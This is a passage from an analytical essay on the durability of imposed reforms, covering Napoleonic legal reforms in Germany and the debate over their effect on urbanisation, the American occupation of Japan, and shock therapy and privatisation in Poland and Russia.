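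The interests of rulers do not explain what happened to the civil code, however. Prussia replaced it in the provinces of Westphalia and Saxony but kept it in the Rhineland, although it would have liked to introduce its own code there. Bavaria kept French law in the Palatinate, and Hesse-Darmstadt kept it in its small province on the left bank of the Rhine, so three governments tolerated foreign law in the same region for decades.

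The third explanation, that the reforms had created groups with a stake in them, fits this case better. By 1810 merchants and manufacturers held about half the seats on the municipal councils of the leading Rhineland towns. After 1815 the Rhenish elite successfully defended the French codes against Prussian officials. This is close to what Dewatripont and Roland meant by building constituencies for reform, although the French had not planned it.

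Nineteen years may not have been necessary for French law to survive. The old Duchy of Berg, across the Rhine, received the civil code only in January 1810, yet it kept French law under Prussia. The nearby County of Mark received the code on the same day and lost it in 1815. Mark had been Prussian before the French came, so Prussia was restoring its own law there, while in Berg Prussian law would have been new. Berg also had businesspeople with good reason to dislike the old order. Edwards tells of a merchant named Brügelmann who tried to open a mechanised spinning mill in the Wupper valley in 1782. A privileged merchants' association and the weavers' guild stopped him, and he built it elsewhere two years later.

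Some of the reforms' defenders in the Rhineland were there before the reforms. Landlords had already lost much of their power by the sixteenth century, and by the time the French arrived most peasants paid rent in cash and had nearly full rights to their farms. The reforms therefore took less from the powerful and suited more people than they would have further east. French rule gave these defenders better laws and more seats on councils.

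No single explanation covers all the territories. Even a sweeping package was easy to repeal where the old dynasty returned and the reforms had few organised defenders, but a reform could survive after only six years in force if a new ruler did not object to it. The civil code survived under several governments on the left bank, where it had been in force longest and had influential defenders. However, nearly all the places with long French rule were also commercially advanced, so the effects of time and local interests are hard to separate. The effect of speed is even harder to isolate, because the slower reform on the left bank lasted better than the rapid one in Westphalia but also had more than twice as long to become established.

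### Did the reforms make towns grow?

Whether the reforms helped the German economy is a separate question from whether they lasted, since a ruler can repeal a beneficial law and keep a harmful one. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to measure the economic benefit by comparing 19 territories, eight of which had been under French rule. They treated the occupation as a natural experiment, arguing that France expanded for defence and ideology rather than choosing places with good economic prospects.

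They measured exposure by the number of years a territory spent under French government, either directly or through a satellite state, excluding purely military occupation. Incomes are unknown for most of the period, so they used urbanisation, the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000, at six dates between 1700 and 1900. Their main comparison covers the 13 territories west of the river Elbe, because serfdom had been much stronger to the east. In 1800 the French-ruled territories were 11.8 per cent urban and the others 8.5 per cent. By 1900 they were 43.6 and 35.6 per cent urban, so the gap had grown from about 3 percentage points to 8.

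A regression then controlled for permanent differences between territories and for changes common to all of them. It showed no benefit by 1850. By 1900, each year of French rule was associated with 0.63 percentage points more urbanisation, or 12 points for a territory with 19 years of French rule. The standard error was 0.41, so this estimate was not statistically significant on its own. The estimates for 1850, 1875 and 1900 were jointly on the edge of significance (p = 0.053). When small territories were given the same weight as large ones, the result was far from significant (p = 0.46).

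The next step was to test whether the reforms themselves were responsible. Acemoglu and colleagues built an index from the number of years for which each of four reforms had been in force:

reform index = (years of civil code + years without serfdom + years of land reform + years without guilds) ÷ 4

For Brunswick in 1850, this gives (6 + 26 + 25 + 7) ÷ 4 = 16. The Rhineland scores 50.25 and Hanover 14.25.

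Some rulers chose to reform without French occupation, as Baden did when it adopted a version of the French code in 1810, and governments whose towns were already growing may have been readier to reform. A simple comparison of the index with urbanisation could therefore mislead. To address this, the researchers used French rule as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that should affect urbanisation only through the reforms. They first predicted each territory's index from its years of French rule, with an effect that grew after 1800, and then related urbanisation to the predicted index. Each extra point on the index, equal to one more year with all four reforms in force, was associated with 0.29 percentage points more urbanisation (standard error 0.10). At that rate, the 36-point difference between the Rhineland and Hanover in 1850 would correspond to a difference of about 10 percentage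 points in urbanisation.

Acemoglu and colleagues wrote that the evidence against a harmful effect was clear, but that the positive effects were significant only in some versions of the analysis. They also noted that faster growth later would not show that the occupation had been good for people, given the plunder and suffering it brought.

### The objections

Kopsidis and Bromley argue that the index rests on wrong dates. They removed serfdom from the index, because it had largely disappeared in western Germany before Napoleon, and changed 31 of the 57 remaining dates. For many states, for example, Acemoglu and colleagues date the civil code to 1900, when a single code came into force throughout Germany, but Kopsidis and Bromley count earlier edicts and constitutions that had much the same effect, such as the Prussian edict of 1807. With their dates, most of the difference between the groups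 disappears. The average index in 1850 is 32.8 for the French-ruled territories, 28.5 for the other western ones and 32.0 for those east of the Elbe.

Some of these changes depend on what one counts as equality before the law. Kopsidis and Bromley treat the reform as continuous in the province of Westphalia after 1815, because Prussia never went back to the old regime. Edwards, who accepts most of their criticism, reports that landlords in most of Prussia outside the Rhineland recovered the right to judge civil disputes among their former serfs and kept it for decades. Acemoglu and colleagues had left out the Prussian code for this reason.

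Acemoglu and colleagues had already tested two of the alternatives in their 2011 appendix. The instrumental-variable estimate was 0.34 when they counted the older Prussian and Bavarian codes and 0.24 when they dropped serfdom, and both remained statistically significant. These checks do not address the claim that the southern states abolished their guilds decades before the dates used in the index.

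The rollbacks also cause a problem for the instrumental-variable method, which requires that more French rule consistently mean more years of reform. Kopsidis and Bromley show that, even on the original dates, reforms accumulated more slowly in territories with three or six years of French rule than in territories with none, because several of the briefly occupied states repealed theirs. The result therefore depends heavily on the Rhineland and the Palatinate. Kopsidis and Bromley say that these two held only 5 per cent of the German population, but the figures in their table give about 14 per cent.

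They attribute the later growth to coal and to industry that predated the French. The Rhineland, Mark and the Kingdom of Saxony industrialised early, and the French never ruled Saxony. Large-scale coal mining took off after 1840, when English technical help had made deeper seams accessible. Acemoglu and colleagues had repeated their regression without Mark, the centre of the Ruhr coalfield, and the estimate for 1900 fell only from 0.63 to 0.55. That check does not account for the Rhineland's own coal or its earlier start. But the rival model is not conclusive either, because it explains urbanisation partly by the share of people working in agriculture, and urbanisation is largely the movement of people from farms to towns.

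Edwards makes the more basic objection that 19 territories are too few. Standard methods exaggerate certainty in such small groups, so he re-estimated the results with a method designed for them. The effect of a year of French rule on urbanisation in 1900 could then lie anywhere between −1.7 and +2.2 percentage points. With Kopsidis and Bromley's dates, the instrumental-variable estimates had no usable limits. This undermines the claim that the reforms did no harm as much as the claim that they helped.

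Edwards then turned to 447 Prussian counties in the later nineteenth century, 238 of which had been under French rule. Lecce and Ogliari had used these data in 2019 to argue that French reforms helped places culturally close to France. Edwards pointed out that western Prussia was richer than the east long before the invasion, and that the French mostly occupied the west. After controlling for each county's longitude and the territory it had formerly belonged to, he found no clear benefit of French rule for teachers' incomes, tax revenue, wages, non-agricultural employment or urbanisation. Counties that had been under French rule for 19 years did no better than those under it for three or six.

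Controlling for longitude does not by itself refute the 2011 study, since Acemoglu and colleagues included it in one of their checks and found a larger effect. Edwards's county comparison is also weak for the Rhineland, where French reform lasted longest, because the French had ruled 67 of its 68 counties, leaving almost no unoccupied neighbours for comparison. Most of the Prussian counties that escaped French rule went through Prussia's own reforms from 1807 onwards. His results therefore mainly compare reforms imposed by an occupier with reforms that a defeated state chose for itself, and provide little evidence of how either would have done against the old order.

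## Occupied Japan, 1945 to 1952

Few cases come closer to a single authority remaking a whole country than the American-led occupation of Japan. The French lost control of their German reforms when they lost a war, but the occupation of Japan ended by treaty, in April 1952. An elected Japanese government could then decide which of the occupation's reforms to keep.

General Douglas MacArthur ran the occupation as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, from his general headquarters (GHQ) in Tokyo. He governed indirectly, with his staff sending instructions to the Japanese cabinet and the ministries drafting most of the laws and carrying them out. The occupation disbanded the army and navy and barred about 200,000 people from public office, most of them military officers and very few of them civil servants. The ministries therefore kept working, whereas the occupiers of Iraq in 2003 dismissed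 senior ministry staff almost at once.

Nearly all the main reforms became law within three years. From 1947, as the Cold War set in, the United States cared less about reforming Japan and more about rebuilding it as an ally. This shift, known as the reverse course, weakened some of the reforms.

| Reform | Start | What changed | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Drafted February 1946, in force May 1947 | Sovereignty passed from the emperor to the people, and Japan renounced war | Never amended, but governments reinterpreted it |
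| Land reform | Law of October 1946 | Tenanted share of farmland fell from 45.9 to 9.9 per cent | Kept |
| Break-up of the zaibatsu (family-owned business groups) | Plan of November 1945, further law of December 1947 | Families lost their holdings, and 325 companies faced a possible break-up | Only 11 of the 325 split up; some broken-up firms later merged again |
| Local police | Law of December 1947 | About 1,600 cities and towns ran their own forces | Opt-out from 1951, abolished in 1954 |
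| Elected school boards | Law of July 1948 | Voters chose the boards that ran local schools | Appointed members from 1956 |

### A constitution in a week

In late 1945 the Japanese cabinet asked a committee under the minister Matsumoto Jōji to suggest changes to the constitution of 1889. Country Studies quotes a Japanese scholar who described the result as "no more than a touching-up" of the old document. A newspaper obtained the committee's work and reported it on 1 February 1946. Agawa (2003) told the US Congress that MacArthur's staff found the work inadequate, partly because it did not clearly place sovereignty in the people.

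MacArthur set out his main principles for a new constitution on 3 February, and his Government Section began drafting the next day. Wilson Quarterly's *Six Days Reinvent Japan* (1996) describes how 25 Americans finished the draft in six days. They worked in secret. Eight committees each took a field, such as the powers of the legislature, and a steering committee combined their drafts into 92 articles, according to the National Diet Library's *GHQ Original Draft*. On 13 February the Americans told Japanese ministers that the Matsumoto plan was unacceptable and handed them the new text. The cabinet accepted the text on 22 February. After an all-night session with the Americans on 4 and 5 March, the government published an outline on 6 March as its own proposal.

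MacArthur wanted to act before other governments gained a say over the constitution, unlike Balcerowicz, who wanted to act before the public lost patience. Japanese politics had little to do with the hurry. The Far Eastern Commission, a body of Allied governments, was due to start work on 26 February, and the National Diet Library's *Formulation of the GHQ Draft and Response of the Japanese Government* explains that the commission would have limited MacArthur's authority over the constitution. When the commission asked him to postpone the April election so that people could consider the draft, he refused.

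Adoption took longer, with the Diet, Japan's parliament, debating the bill from June to October. The National Diet Library's *Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet* records that the lower house approved it by 421 votes to 8 in August. Members also made substantive changes, including rewording Article 9, which renounces war, and adding a paragraph on the right to life. The library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet* lists these and other amendments.

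MacArthur ordered his staff to remove a clause that would have made their draft constitution harder to undo. The clause, which had divided the drafters, would have barred any future amendment that limited or cancelled the freedoms the constitution guaranteed, according to the National Diet Library's *GHQ Draft, February 13, 1946*.

The Far Eastern Commission went further and decided in October 1946 that it and the Diet should review the constitution after one to two years. MacArthur told the prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru, by letter in January 1947, and Yoshida replied, in effect, only that he had read it. The commission did not announce the decision until March 1948, as the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 5 Enactment of the Constitution of Japan* shows. *Forgotten Sequel*, by Koseki and Moore, reports that the review became an issue in Japan that August but produced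 no amendment. The constitution thus had the formal features of a staged reform, including a set time to decide whether to continue, but nobody with power wanted to use it. The missed review is also weak evidence that the Japanese approved of the text, because its writers were still occupying the country.

### Land for tenants

Before the land reform, tenants worked nearly half of Japan's farmland and commonly paid 50 to 60 per cent of the crop in rent. Under the law of October 1946, the state bought all the land of absentee landlords, and any land beyond about one hectare that resident landlords rented out, and sold it to the tenants. *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system* gives the totals as 1.74 million hectares and 4.75 million buyers. Most of the transfers took place in 1948 and 1949.

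Landlords bore much of the cost. The law set the price of paddy land at 40 times the 1945 rent, with no allowance for inflation (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025, *A Taste of Communists’ Own Medicine*). By their figures, consumer prices rose by more than 610 per cent in 1946 and at least doubled in 1947. At those rates, a price fixed at the start of 1946 lost more than nine-tenths of its real value in two years.

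Villagers did much of the work of land reform. Each village elected a land commission of five tenants, three landlords and two farmers who owned their land, and the commission decided which plots the state should buy. Tenants, who stood to gain, held half the elected seats.

While the transfers were still going on, Grad's *Land Reform in Japan* (1948) predicted that the land reform, if it succeeded, might have more lasting results than any other. The reform did last. In 1952 the Diet passed a law that kept the limits on landholding, and a government that wanted to restore the old system after that would have had to take farms from millions of households. Former landlords campaigned for redress for years, and in 1965 they won extra payments but no land.

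Chiang and colleagues tested whether the new landowners changed Japanese politics. They compared 6,408 villages, towns and cities in the 1955 election, controlling for how each had voted in 1947. Where the share of households that had received land was 24.5 percentage points higher, the two main conservative parties won about 1.5 points more of the vote. In the average locality 49 per cent of households received land, which implies a gain of about 3 points, out of a 13-point rise in the conservative vote between 1947 and 1955. A second method, based on how much of each locality was flat, gave somewhat larger effects.

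The effect was modest, but it favoured the parties that might otherwise have sided with the landlords. Chiang and colleagues think that owning land made people want political stability. Gratitude is a less likely motive, because the Socialists lost votes where more people received land, even though they had also backed the reform and led the government during part of it. However, the direct evidence about motives comes from Taiwan, where the government carried out a similar reform in 1953.

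Economists disagree about how much the reform helped farming. Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, argues that farm output grew after the war for other reasons, possibly better technical knowledge and renewed supplies of fertiliser, and that the pre-war structure of production remained. Kitamura (2022), in *Tillers of Prosperity*, finds that the reform sped up the use of machines and the movement of workers from farms to cities. Even if Kawagoe is right, the reform would have been just as hard to undo.

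### The reforms that Japan cut back

The zaibatsu were groups of banks, mines, factories and trading firms that rich families controlled through holding companies. The four largest, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, held about a quarter of Japan's corporate capital at the end of the war. In November 1945 GHQ approved a plan for the families to hand their shares to a public commission, which would sell them. A law of December 1947 also allowed the commission to split up large companies, and it soon listed 325 candidates.

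By then, American taxpayers were paying for much of Japan's food, and Washington wanted Japanese factories to recover. A board of American businessmen reviewed the list, and the commission acted against only 18 companies, splitting 11 of them. GHQ had broken up the trading companies of Mitsui and Mitsubishi in 1947, but most of Mitsubishi's fragments had merged again by 1954 and Mitsui's by 1959. The old groups partly re-formed around their banks, with member companies owning one another's shares. But the families never regained control, and holding companies of the old kind remained illegal until 1997.

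The police reform broke up a centralised system that dated from the 1870s. From 1948, every city and town with more than 5,000 people had to run its own force, while a national rural police covered the rest of the country. Many towns could not afford this. In 1951, before the occupation ended, the Diet let towns vote to give up their forces, and most did. In 1954, Yoshida's government merged the remaining forces into prefectural ones under a National Police Agency, but it kept the civilian commissions that the occupation had created to supervise the police.

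Elected school boards lasted only slightly longer. Voters chose the first ones in October 1948, in the prefectures and the largest cities, and the system reached every municipality in 1952. Candidates backed by the teachers' union won many seats, which conservatives resented. In 1956 the government had governors and mayors appoint board members instead, with the consent of local assemblies. Opposition was so fierce that the president of the upper house called police into the chamber to get the bill passed.

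The occupiers began many of these reversals, and could do so easily because they still controlled both the policy and the people enforcing it. They also readmitted most of the people they had purged. One of them, Hatoyama Ichirō, returned to politics in 1951 and was prime minister when Japan abolished its elected school boards. The occupiers changed course because Washington's aims had changed, not simply because GHQ had learned that its reforms were failing. Washington now put economic recovery first, so a test of whether the reforms made Japan more democratic would have had little bearing on its policy.

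### Why some reforms lasted

Whether a reform lasted depended less on how early it began than on whether it still served American aims. Speed does not explain the results, since the Americans drafted the constitution in a week and it lasted, while the school boards, introduced over four years, did not. The starting date seems a better guide than speed. The constitution and the land law had both passed by the end of 1946, before the reverse course, and the police law, the company law and the school boards all came later. In the zaibatsu programme, the early measures ended the families' control, while the later company splits were abandoned. But most land changed hands in 1948 and 1949, well into the reverse course, and American advisers still supported land reform because they saw it as a way to fight communism.

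The land reform most likely survived because it created new owners. The sale of zaibatsu shares also created many new owners, but individuals' holdings fell from about 69 per cent of listed shares in 1949 to little more than half by 1955. Households could sell their shares for cash in a hard year and then had no reason to defend the reform, whereas farmers depended on their land for a living, and the law restricted its sale. Townspeople gained control of their local police but also had to pay for them, which many preferred not to do. The school boards had committed defenders, including teachers and university presidents, but the government had enough votes in the Diet to defeat them.

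Hatoyama's government provides a good comparison because it wanted to change both the elected school boards and the constitution. Replacing the boards required an ordinary majority, while amending the constitution required two-thirds of all the members of each chamber and then a majority in a referendum. In the election of February 1955, the two conservative parties won 297 of the 467 seats in the lower house, 15 short of two-thirds. The government replaced the elected boards but did not amend the constitution. An official commission then studied the constitution until 1964, but it did not report a majority view in favour of revision.

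Changing the constitution was much easier for the occupiers than for their successors. The 1889 constitution had also required two-thirds majorities, but in 1946 members of the Diet knew what MacArthur wanted, and his censors suppressed any mention of who had written the draft. MacArthur did not need the clause he struck out, because ordinary party competition made a two-thirds majority very hard to reach.

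Governments changed how the constitution was applied without amending its text. Under Article 9, Japan may not maintain land, sea or air forces. MacArthur himself ordered the creation of a police reserve of 75,000 when the Korean War broke out in 1950, and it grew into the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. In 2014 the cabinet decided that the constitution allowed a limited right to help defend an ally. The constitution's text is therefore a poor measure of how much of the occupation's original policy survives.

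### Amendment in late 2026

Japan's constitution turned 80 in November 2026 and is the world's oldest unamended constitution. Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae wants to amend it. In February 2026 her Liberal Democratic Party won 316 of the 465 seats in the lower house, the first time since the war that one party had won two-thirds, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi to push constitutional reform with new supermajority in Diet*. But *Japan Constitution at Critical Juncture 80 Years On* (Jiji Press, 2026) notes that the governing coalition lacks even an ordinary majority in the upper house. Half of that chamber's seats are up for election in 2028.

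Takaichi hopes to have a proposal "in sight" by her party's convention in February 2027. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reports that the parties have discussed an outline of an emergency clause but have not set up a committee to draft amendments. The coalition partners disagree about Article 9. The Liberal Democrats would keep its wording and add a mention of the Self-Defense Forces, while the Japan Innovation Party would delete the ban on armed forces and provide for a national defence force.

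Public opinion is another obstacle to revising Article 9. In a 2025 Kyodo News poll, voters were evenly split on revision. Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, finds that voters broadly support a stronger defence but do not share the ruling party's view that Article 9 must change. Reinterpretation may have helped preserve the text, because voters who want stronger armed forces can already have them without changing it.

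### How much of the work was Japanese

The remaining explanation is that reforms lasted when they matched what some Japanese had already wanted. Many historians of the occupation stress this and argue that MacArthur had less control than his formal powers suggest. Few of his American staff could read Japanese, and they depended on Japanese officials to turn instructions into law. Some of those officials had their own reform plans, which conservatives had blocked before the war. In 1931, for example, the lower house passed bills to let women vote in local elections and to recognise trade unions, but the House of Peers, the aristocratic upper chamber, kept both from becoming law. Japanese ministers took up both ideas again within weeks of the surrender.

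The agriculture ministry had tried to strengthen tenants' rights since the 1920s, and wartime rules had already cut landlords' incomes by setting a lower rice price for them than for growers. In late 1945, Japanese officials drafted a land reform before MacArthur ordered one. The constitution also had Japanese forerunners. In December 1945, a private group of scholars and journalists published a draft that gave sovereignty to the people and left the emperor a ceremonial role. A lawyer at GHQ studied it with approval a few weeks before the Americans wrote their own draft.

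This argument can be overstated. The ministry's land law would have left most tenanted land with the landlords, and the stricter limits came from a proposal by the British Commonwealth's delegate on an Allied advisory council. Chiang and colleagues cite the sociologist Ronald Dore's judgement that the land reform succeeded because the occupation forces enforced it firmly. The cabinet's own constitutional plan was also very different from the one that passed. Often the Japanese had plans for reform but needed the occupiers' power to overrule the people who had blocked them. A government facing the vetoes that Martinelli and Tommasi describe would have no outside power to overrule its opponents.

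Land reform had both earlier Japanese support and millions of new owners, so we cannot tell from its survival which mattered more. The police and school board reforms had less earlier support and fewer people with a stake in keeping them. Career officials from centralised ministries had to make both systems work, and officials with the same background drafted the 1954 and 1956 laws that replaced those systems.

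## Poland and Russia: speed as a way to prevent reversal

The reformers who dismantled central planning in Poland and Russia had no occupying army to support them and could lose office within months. They expected opposition to grow as prices and unemployment rose. They therefore tried to change so much at the start that even a hostile successor would have to keep most of it.

### The reformers' case

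In September 1989 a government led by Solidarity, the trade union that had opposed communist rule, took office in Poland as hyperinflation was breaking out. Its American advisers already had a plan, which Lipton and Sachs (1989) set out in *Summary of the Proposed Economic Program of Solidarity*. It called for a "sudden and comprehensive jump" to a market economy and promised stable prices and an end to shortages within months. The summary itself calls the strategy a "shock" approach, although Sieroń complains that gradualists attached the loaded phrase "shock therapy" to such programmes.

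Balcerowicz wanted to act before the public lost patience, and he and his advisers thought that each reform depended on the others. They also doubted that the state could manage a more delicate approach. Lipton and Sachs pointed out that the new government had inherited a civil service of lifelong planners with close ties to the managers of state firms. It could not rely on them to regulate monopoly prices or choose which young industries to protect, so simple free-market rules would work better even where economic theory recommended a subtler policy. Competition from imports could discipline Poland's state industrial firms, which averaged 1,132 employees, before anyone had broken them up.

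Foreign governments gave Poland another reason to hurry. Western governments held two-thirds of Poland's debt, and Balcerowicz, quoted by Sieroń, thought they would reduce it only in return for a radical programme. Bronisław Geremek, a Solidarity leader, thought that the same programme was Poland's only way into the European economic order and that Europe would not wait.

The wish to stop later governments from reversing reform was strongest in Russia. Anatoly Chubais took charge of the state property committee in October 1991. According to *Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993), there was no privatisation programme at the time, and politicians were still debating whether to privatise before bringing inflation and the budget under control. Chubais later said that his main aim had been to make a return to communism impossible.

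He also had a practical reason not to wait. The economist Anders Åslund, who advised the Russian government, recalled in The Moscow Times' *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010) that managers were already taking over state property. A Soviet leasing scheme let them buy their own firms, and a law of May 1988 let them set up private cooperatives, to which they moved the assets of thousands of state companies. Unlike the valley in the standard example of option value, which stays as it is while its owner waits for news, Russia's state industry was losing assets every month, so waiting would not have kept the choice open.

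Giving shares to the whole population was a way to limit the managers' share, but the reformers also needed the managers' cooperation. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *Voucher Privatization*, say that politics largely dictated both the decision to privatise on a mass scale and the design of the programmes. World Bank evaluators later defended most of the early privatisers on similar grounds, saying that the privatisers first wanted to cut the political ties between firms and the state, and accepted that efficiency and fairness would have to come later. The evaluators add that the strategy relied on millions of inexperienced and often suspicious shareholders to lobby for better laws, although there was little historical evidence that institutions develop that way.

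### Fast on prices, different on ownership

Poland freed most prices on 1 January 1990. At the same time it cut subsidies, opened foreign trade, let importers buy foreign currency at the official rate and taxed state firms that raised wages too fast. Consumer prices rose by about 80 per cent in January but by less than 5 per cent in March.

Russia freed most prices on 2 January 1992, a week after the Soviet Union ceased to exist, but it kept control of energy prices. Its central bank continued to lend heavily to state firms, and consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992. The central banks of other former Soviet republics contributed to the inflation because they could still create rouble credit, which left Moscow without full control of its own currency.

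The two countries differed most in what they did with large firms. Poland disposed of its shops quickly, but workers' councils could block the sale of a factory, and the government sold large firms one by one. In *Privatization in Eastern Europe*, Sachs and Lipton called privatisation the most difficult of the main reforms but still wanted a rapid transfer. Sachs (1992) reports in *The Economic Transformation of Eastern Europe* that pressure from organised interest groups had slowed privatisation by then, and discusses vouchers as a way to speed it up. Poland did not start a mass privatisation programme until 1995, and it covered only 512 firms.

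In Russia, every citizen could collect a voucher from October 1992 and exchange it for shares. Most firms chose a variant that let managers and workers buy 51 per cent of the shares at a price that inflation soon made trivial. By September 1993 more than a fifth of industrial workers were in privatised firms. *Privatizing Russia*, a book by Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, reports that the programme ended on 1 July 1994 with two-thirds of industry in private hands and 40 million shareholders. The three had helped to run the programme and called it one of the most remarkable reforms in recent history. On average, managers and workers held about two-thirds of the shares in their own firms.

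| | Poland | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Freed January 1990 | Freed January 1992, except energy |
| Large firms | Sold gradually from 1990 | About 15,000 privatised, 1992–94 |
| Official output | Fell about 18 per cent in two years, then grew | Fell about 40 per cent by 1998 |
| Ex-communists in power | Led the government 1993–97 | Largest party in parliament from 1995, never won the presidency |
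| Later reversals | State bought back some companies | State took back some companies, including most of the oil company Yukos |

Poland moved fast on measures that a later government could repeal by decree, but slowly on privatisation, which would be hardest to undo. Russia moved fast on both. In the worked example of staged reform, staging loses its value when the government starts with the step that is hardest to undo, so Poland kept more of the benefit of staging than the label "big bang" suggests. This was hardly deliberate, since Poland's best-known advisers wanted privatisation to go faster.

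### Measuring the recession

The official figures exaggerate how much people lost, at least in Poland. Lipton and Sachs explained why with a model of shortage. Suppose shops have goods worth 80 at official prices, while people have 100 to spend. People compete for the goods by queuing or by paying middlemen to queue, and in the model this wastes time worth a fifth of the goods. If the government lets prices rise by 25 per cent, measured real income falls by 20 per cent, but people still get the same goods and no longer have to queue for them. A Warsaw editor told a journalist in early 1990 that he cried when he paid for petrol but was delighted that he no longer had to hunt for it.

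Sieroń cites an estimate that Polish output fell by about 7 per cent in 1990–91, not the 18 per cent shown in official figures, which missed new private firms and counted goods that nobody had wanted. Similar corrections would reduce Russia's losses but would not close such a large gap. By Sieroń's figures, Poland's income per person rose from 31 per cent of Germany's in 1990 to 70 per cent in 2023, and from 61 to 109 per cent of Hungary's.

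### What the ex-communists did when they came back

Polish voters removed the reformers in September 1993, although the economy had been growing again since 1992. The winners were the successor to the communist party and its ally, the Peasant Party. Their finance minister from 1994 to 1997 was Grzegorz Kołodko, an economist who called the 1990 programme "shock without therapy". The government slowed the sale of large firms but kept free prices and open trade.

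Reforms also survived changes of government in most of the region. In *Winners Take All*, Hellman (1998) looked at six countries where voters had thrown out reforming governments: Poland, Hungary, Slovakia, Bulgaria, Estonia and Lithuania. He used a World Bank index that scored each country every year from 0 to 1 on the freedom of domestic prices, foreign trade and private business. Up to the end of 1994, he found declines only in Bulgaria and Slovakia, both from 0.9 to 0.8. In Hungary and Lithuania, the returning socialists even adopted tough austerity programmes. Russia made its greatest progress in large-scale privatisation after its reforming prime minister, Yegor Gaidar, had been forced out.

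The clearest counter-example is Bulgaria, just after Hellman's data end. Its socialist government extended price controls in 1995 and 1996, and a banking crisis and hyperinflation drove it from office in early 1997.

The survival of Poland's reforms is weak evidence that speed protected them, because Hungary's socialists also kept their country's reforms, even though Hungary had rejected the radical approach. The Polish government also had a strong reason to continue, because Poland applied to join the European Union in April 1994, about seven months after the ex-communists' victory, and the EU required new members to have a functioning market economy.

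Privatisation proved reversible in both countries, one company at a time. In 2017 Polish state-controlled institutions paid 10.6 billion zlotys (about 2.5 billion euros) to buy back a third of Bank Pekao, which Poland had sold to foreign investors in 1999. The Russian government imprisoned the head of Yukos, sent the company enormous tax bills and in 2004 auctioned its main oilfields, which ended up with the state company Rosneft. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority owners about 50 billion dollars, which Russia has refused to pay. Private ownership in Russia was therefore hard to reverse only while the state was too weak, or too dependent on the new owners, to try.

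### The winners who stopped halfway

Reformers had mostly worried about the people who would lose from reform. They assumed that conditions would get worse before they improved, and that pensioners, strikers and the unemployed would vote the reforms down before the gains arrived. Many therefore concluded that a reforming government needed protection from public pressure for the first few years.

Hellman found the opposite pattern in the post-communist countries, where the governments that reformed furthest changed hands often. Poland had seven prime ministers and three presidents between 1990 and 1997. Countries in the advanced and intermediate reform groups changed their chief executive three or four times on average by the end of 1995, and those in the slow groups at most once. Leaders who had little to fear from voters mostly reformed partially or not at all.

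He argued that the early winners were the main obstacle to completing reform. When a government frees some prices and not others, anyone who can buy at the controlled price and sell at the free one can make a fortune. Managers bought oil and gas cheaply at home and sold them abroad at world prices. Others took subsidised state loans meant to keep factories running and lent the money on at high interest. These people supported reform until the next step threatened their profits. They then had good reason to block further reform, but not to restore the old system, under which they could not have made such profits. Bankers opposed measures against inflation, local officials kept competitors out of their regions, and managers who had become owners stripped their firms of assets.

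Hellman's account answers Roland's objection to the idea of a partial-reform trap, because he identified the groups that keep a half-finished reform in place and explained their advantage. The winners are few and rich, and each has a great deal at stake, while the costs of partial reform are spread over everyone else. The winners also do not need to win elections, because reform consists of many separate decisions made between elections, and they can block the few that matter to them.

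To test the argument, he grouped the countries by how far they had liberalised and compared the groups' output and income inequality. He measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it.

| Reform group | Output in 1994 (1989 = 100) | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83 | 18 per cent |
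| High intermediate | 65 | 43 per cent |
| Low intermediate | 57 | 53 per cent |
| Slow | 72 | 30 per cent |

The intermediate groups did worse on both measures than even the countries that had hardly reformed. They also had the most uneven scores across nine areas of reform, such as banking, competition policy and privatisation, which supports the view that they were stuck partway. In Russia, inequality doubled, and the richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points.

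Hellman says that these figures cannot prove cause and effect. Each group contains only a handful of countries, and a weak state could produce half-finished reforms, falling output and rising inequality at once. But the figures contradict the prediction that the most radical reformers would suffer the deepest recessions.

Russia's experience fits his mechanism closely. In late 1995 the government, short of money and facing a presidential election, handed large stakes in its best companies to a few banks in return for loans. A 45 per cent stake in Yukos went for 159 million dollars, and 38 per cent of Norilsk Nickel, the country's main nickel producer, for 170 million. The banks could not sell the shares until after the 1996 election, so they had a strong reason to help Boris Yeltsin defeat his communist opponent, and they did. The privatisers had wanted owners who would resist a return to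 communism. The new owners did resist it, but they also resisted open auctions, effective taxation and protection for small shareholders, so making the first reform hard to reverse made later reforms harder to adopt.

Neither fast nor slow reform avoids this danger entirely. Hellman notes that a government can free prices far more quickly than it can break up a monopoly or teach banks to assess a loan, so even a comprehensive reform passes through a stage with large price gaps. His model predicts that early winners gain less under a comprehensive reform, which reduces resistance. This supports reforming many areas together, but not privatising quickly while energy prices, bank lending and company law remain unreformed.

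### What the cross-country studies found

Many researchers who compared growth across the whole region found that countries further along in reform grew faster. Sieroń concludes from this literature that rapid reform was the better strategy and was also less costly in the short run. He gives particular weight to the Baltic states, which reformed more radically than the other former Soviet republics and outperformed them.

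Much of this evidence measures how far a country's reforms had progressed by a certain date. A country with a high score may have moved fast, started early or had little to change. Growth also makes reform easier, so a simple correlation between the two exaggerates reform's effect on growth.

Popov (2007), in *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered*, analysed the recession and the recovery separately in 28 countries, including China, Vietnam and Mongolia. He attributes the fall in output mainly to the distorted industries and trade patterns left by planning and to the collapse of state institutions. Fast liberalisation made the fall worse, to the extent that political conditions determined its speed. During the recovery, further liberalisation helped growth and the inherited distortions no longer mattered. Capable institutions helped in both periods. The results broadly held, though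 they were somewhat weaker, when he changed the year dividing the two periods.

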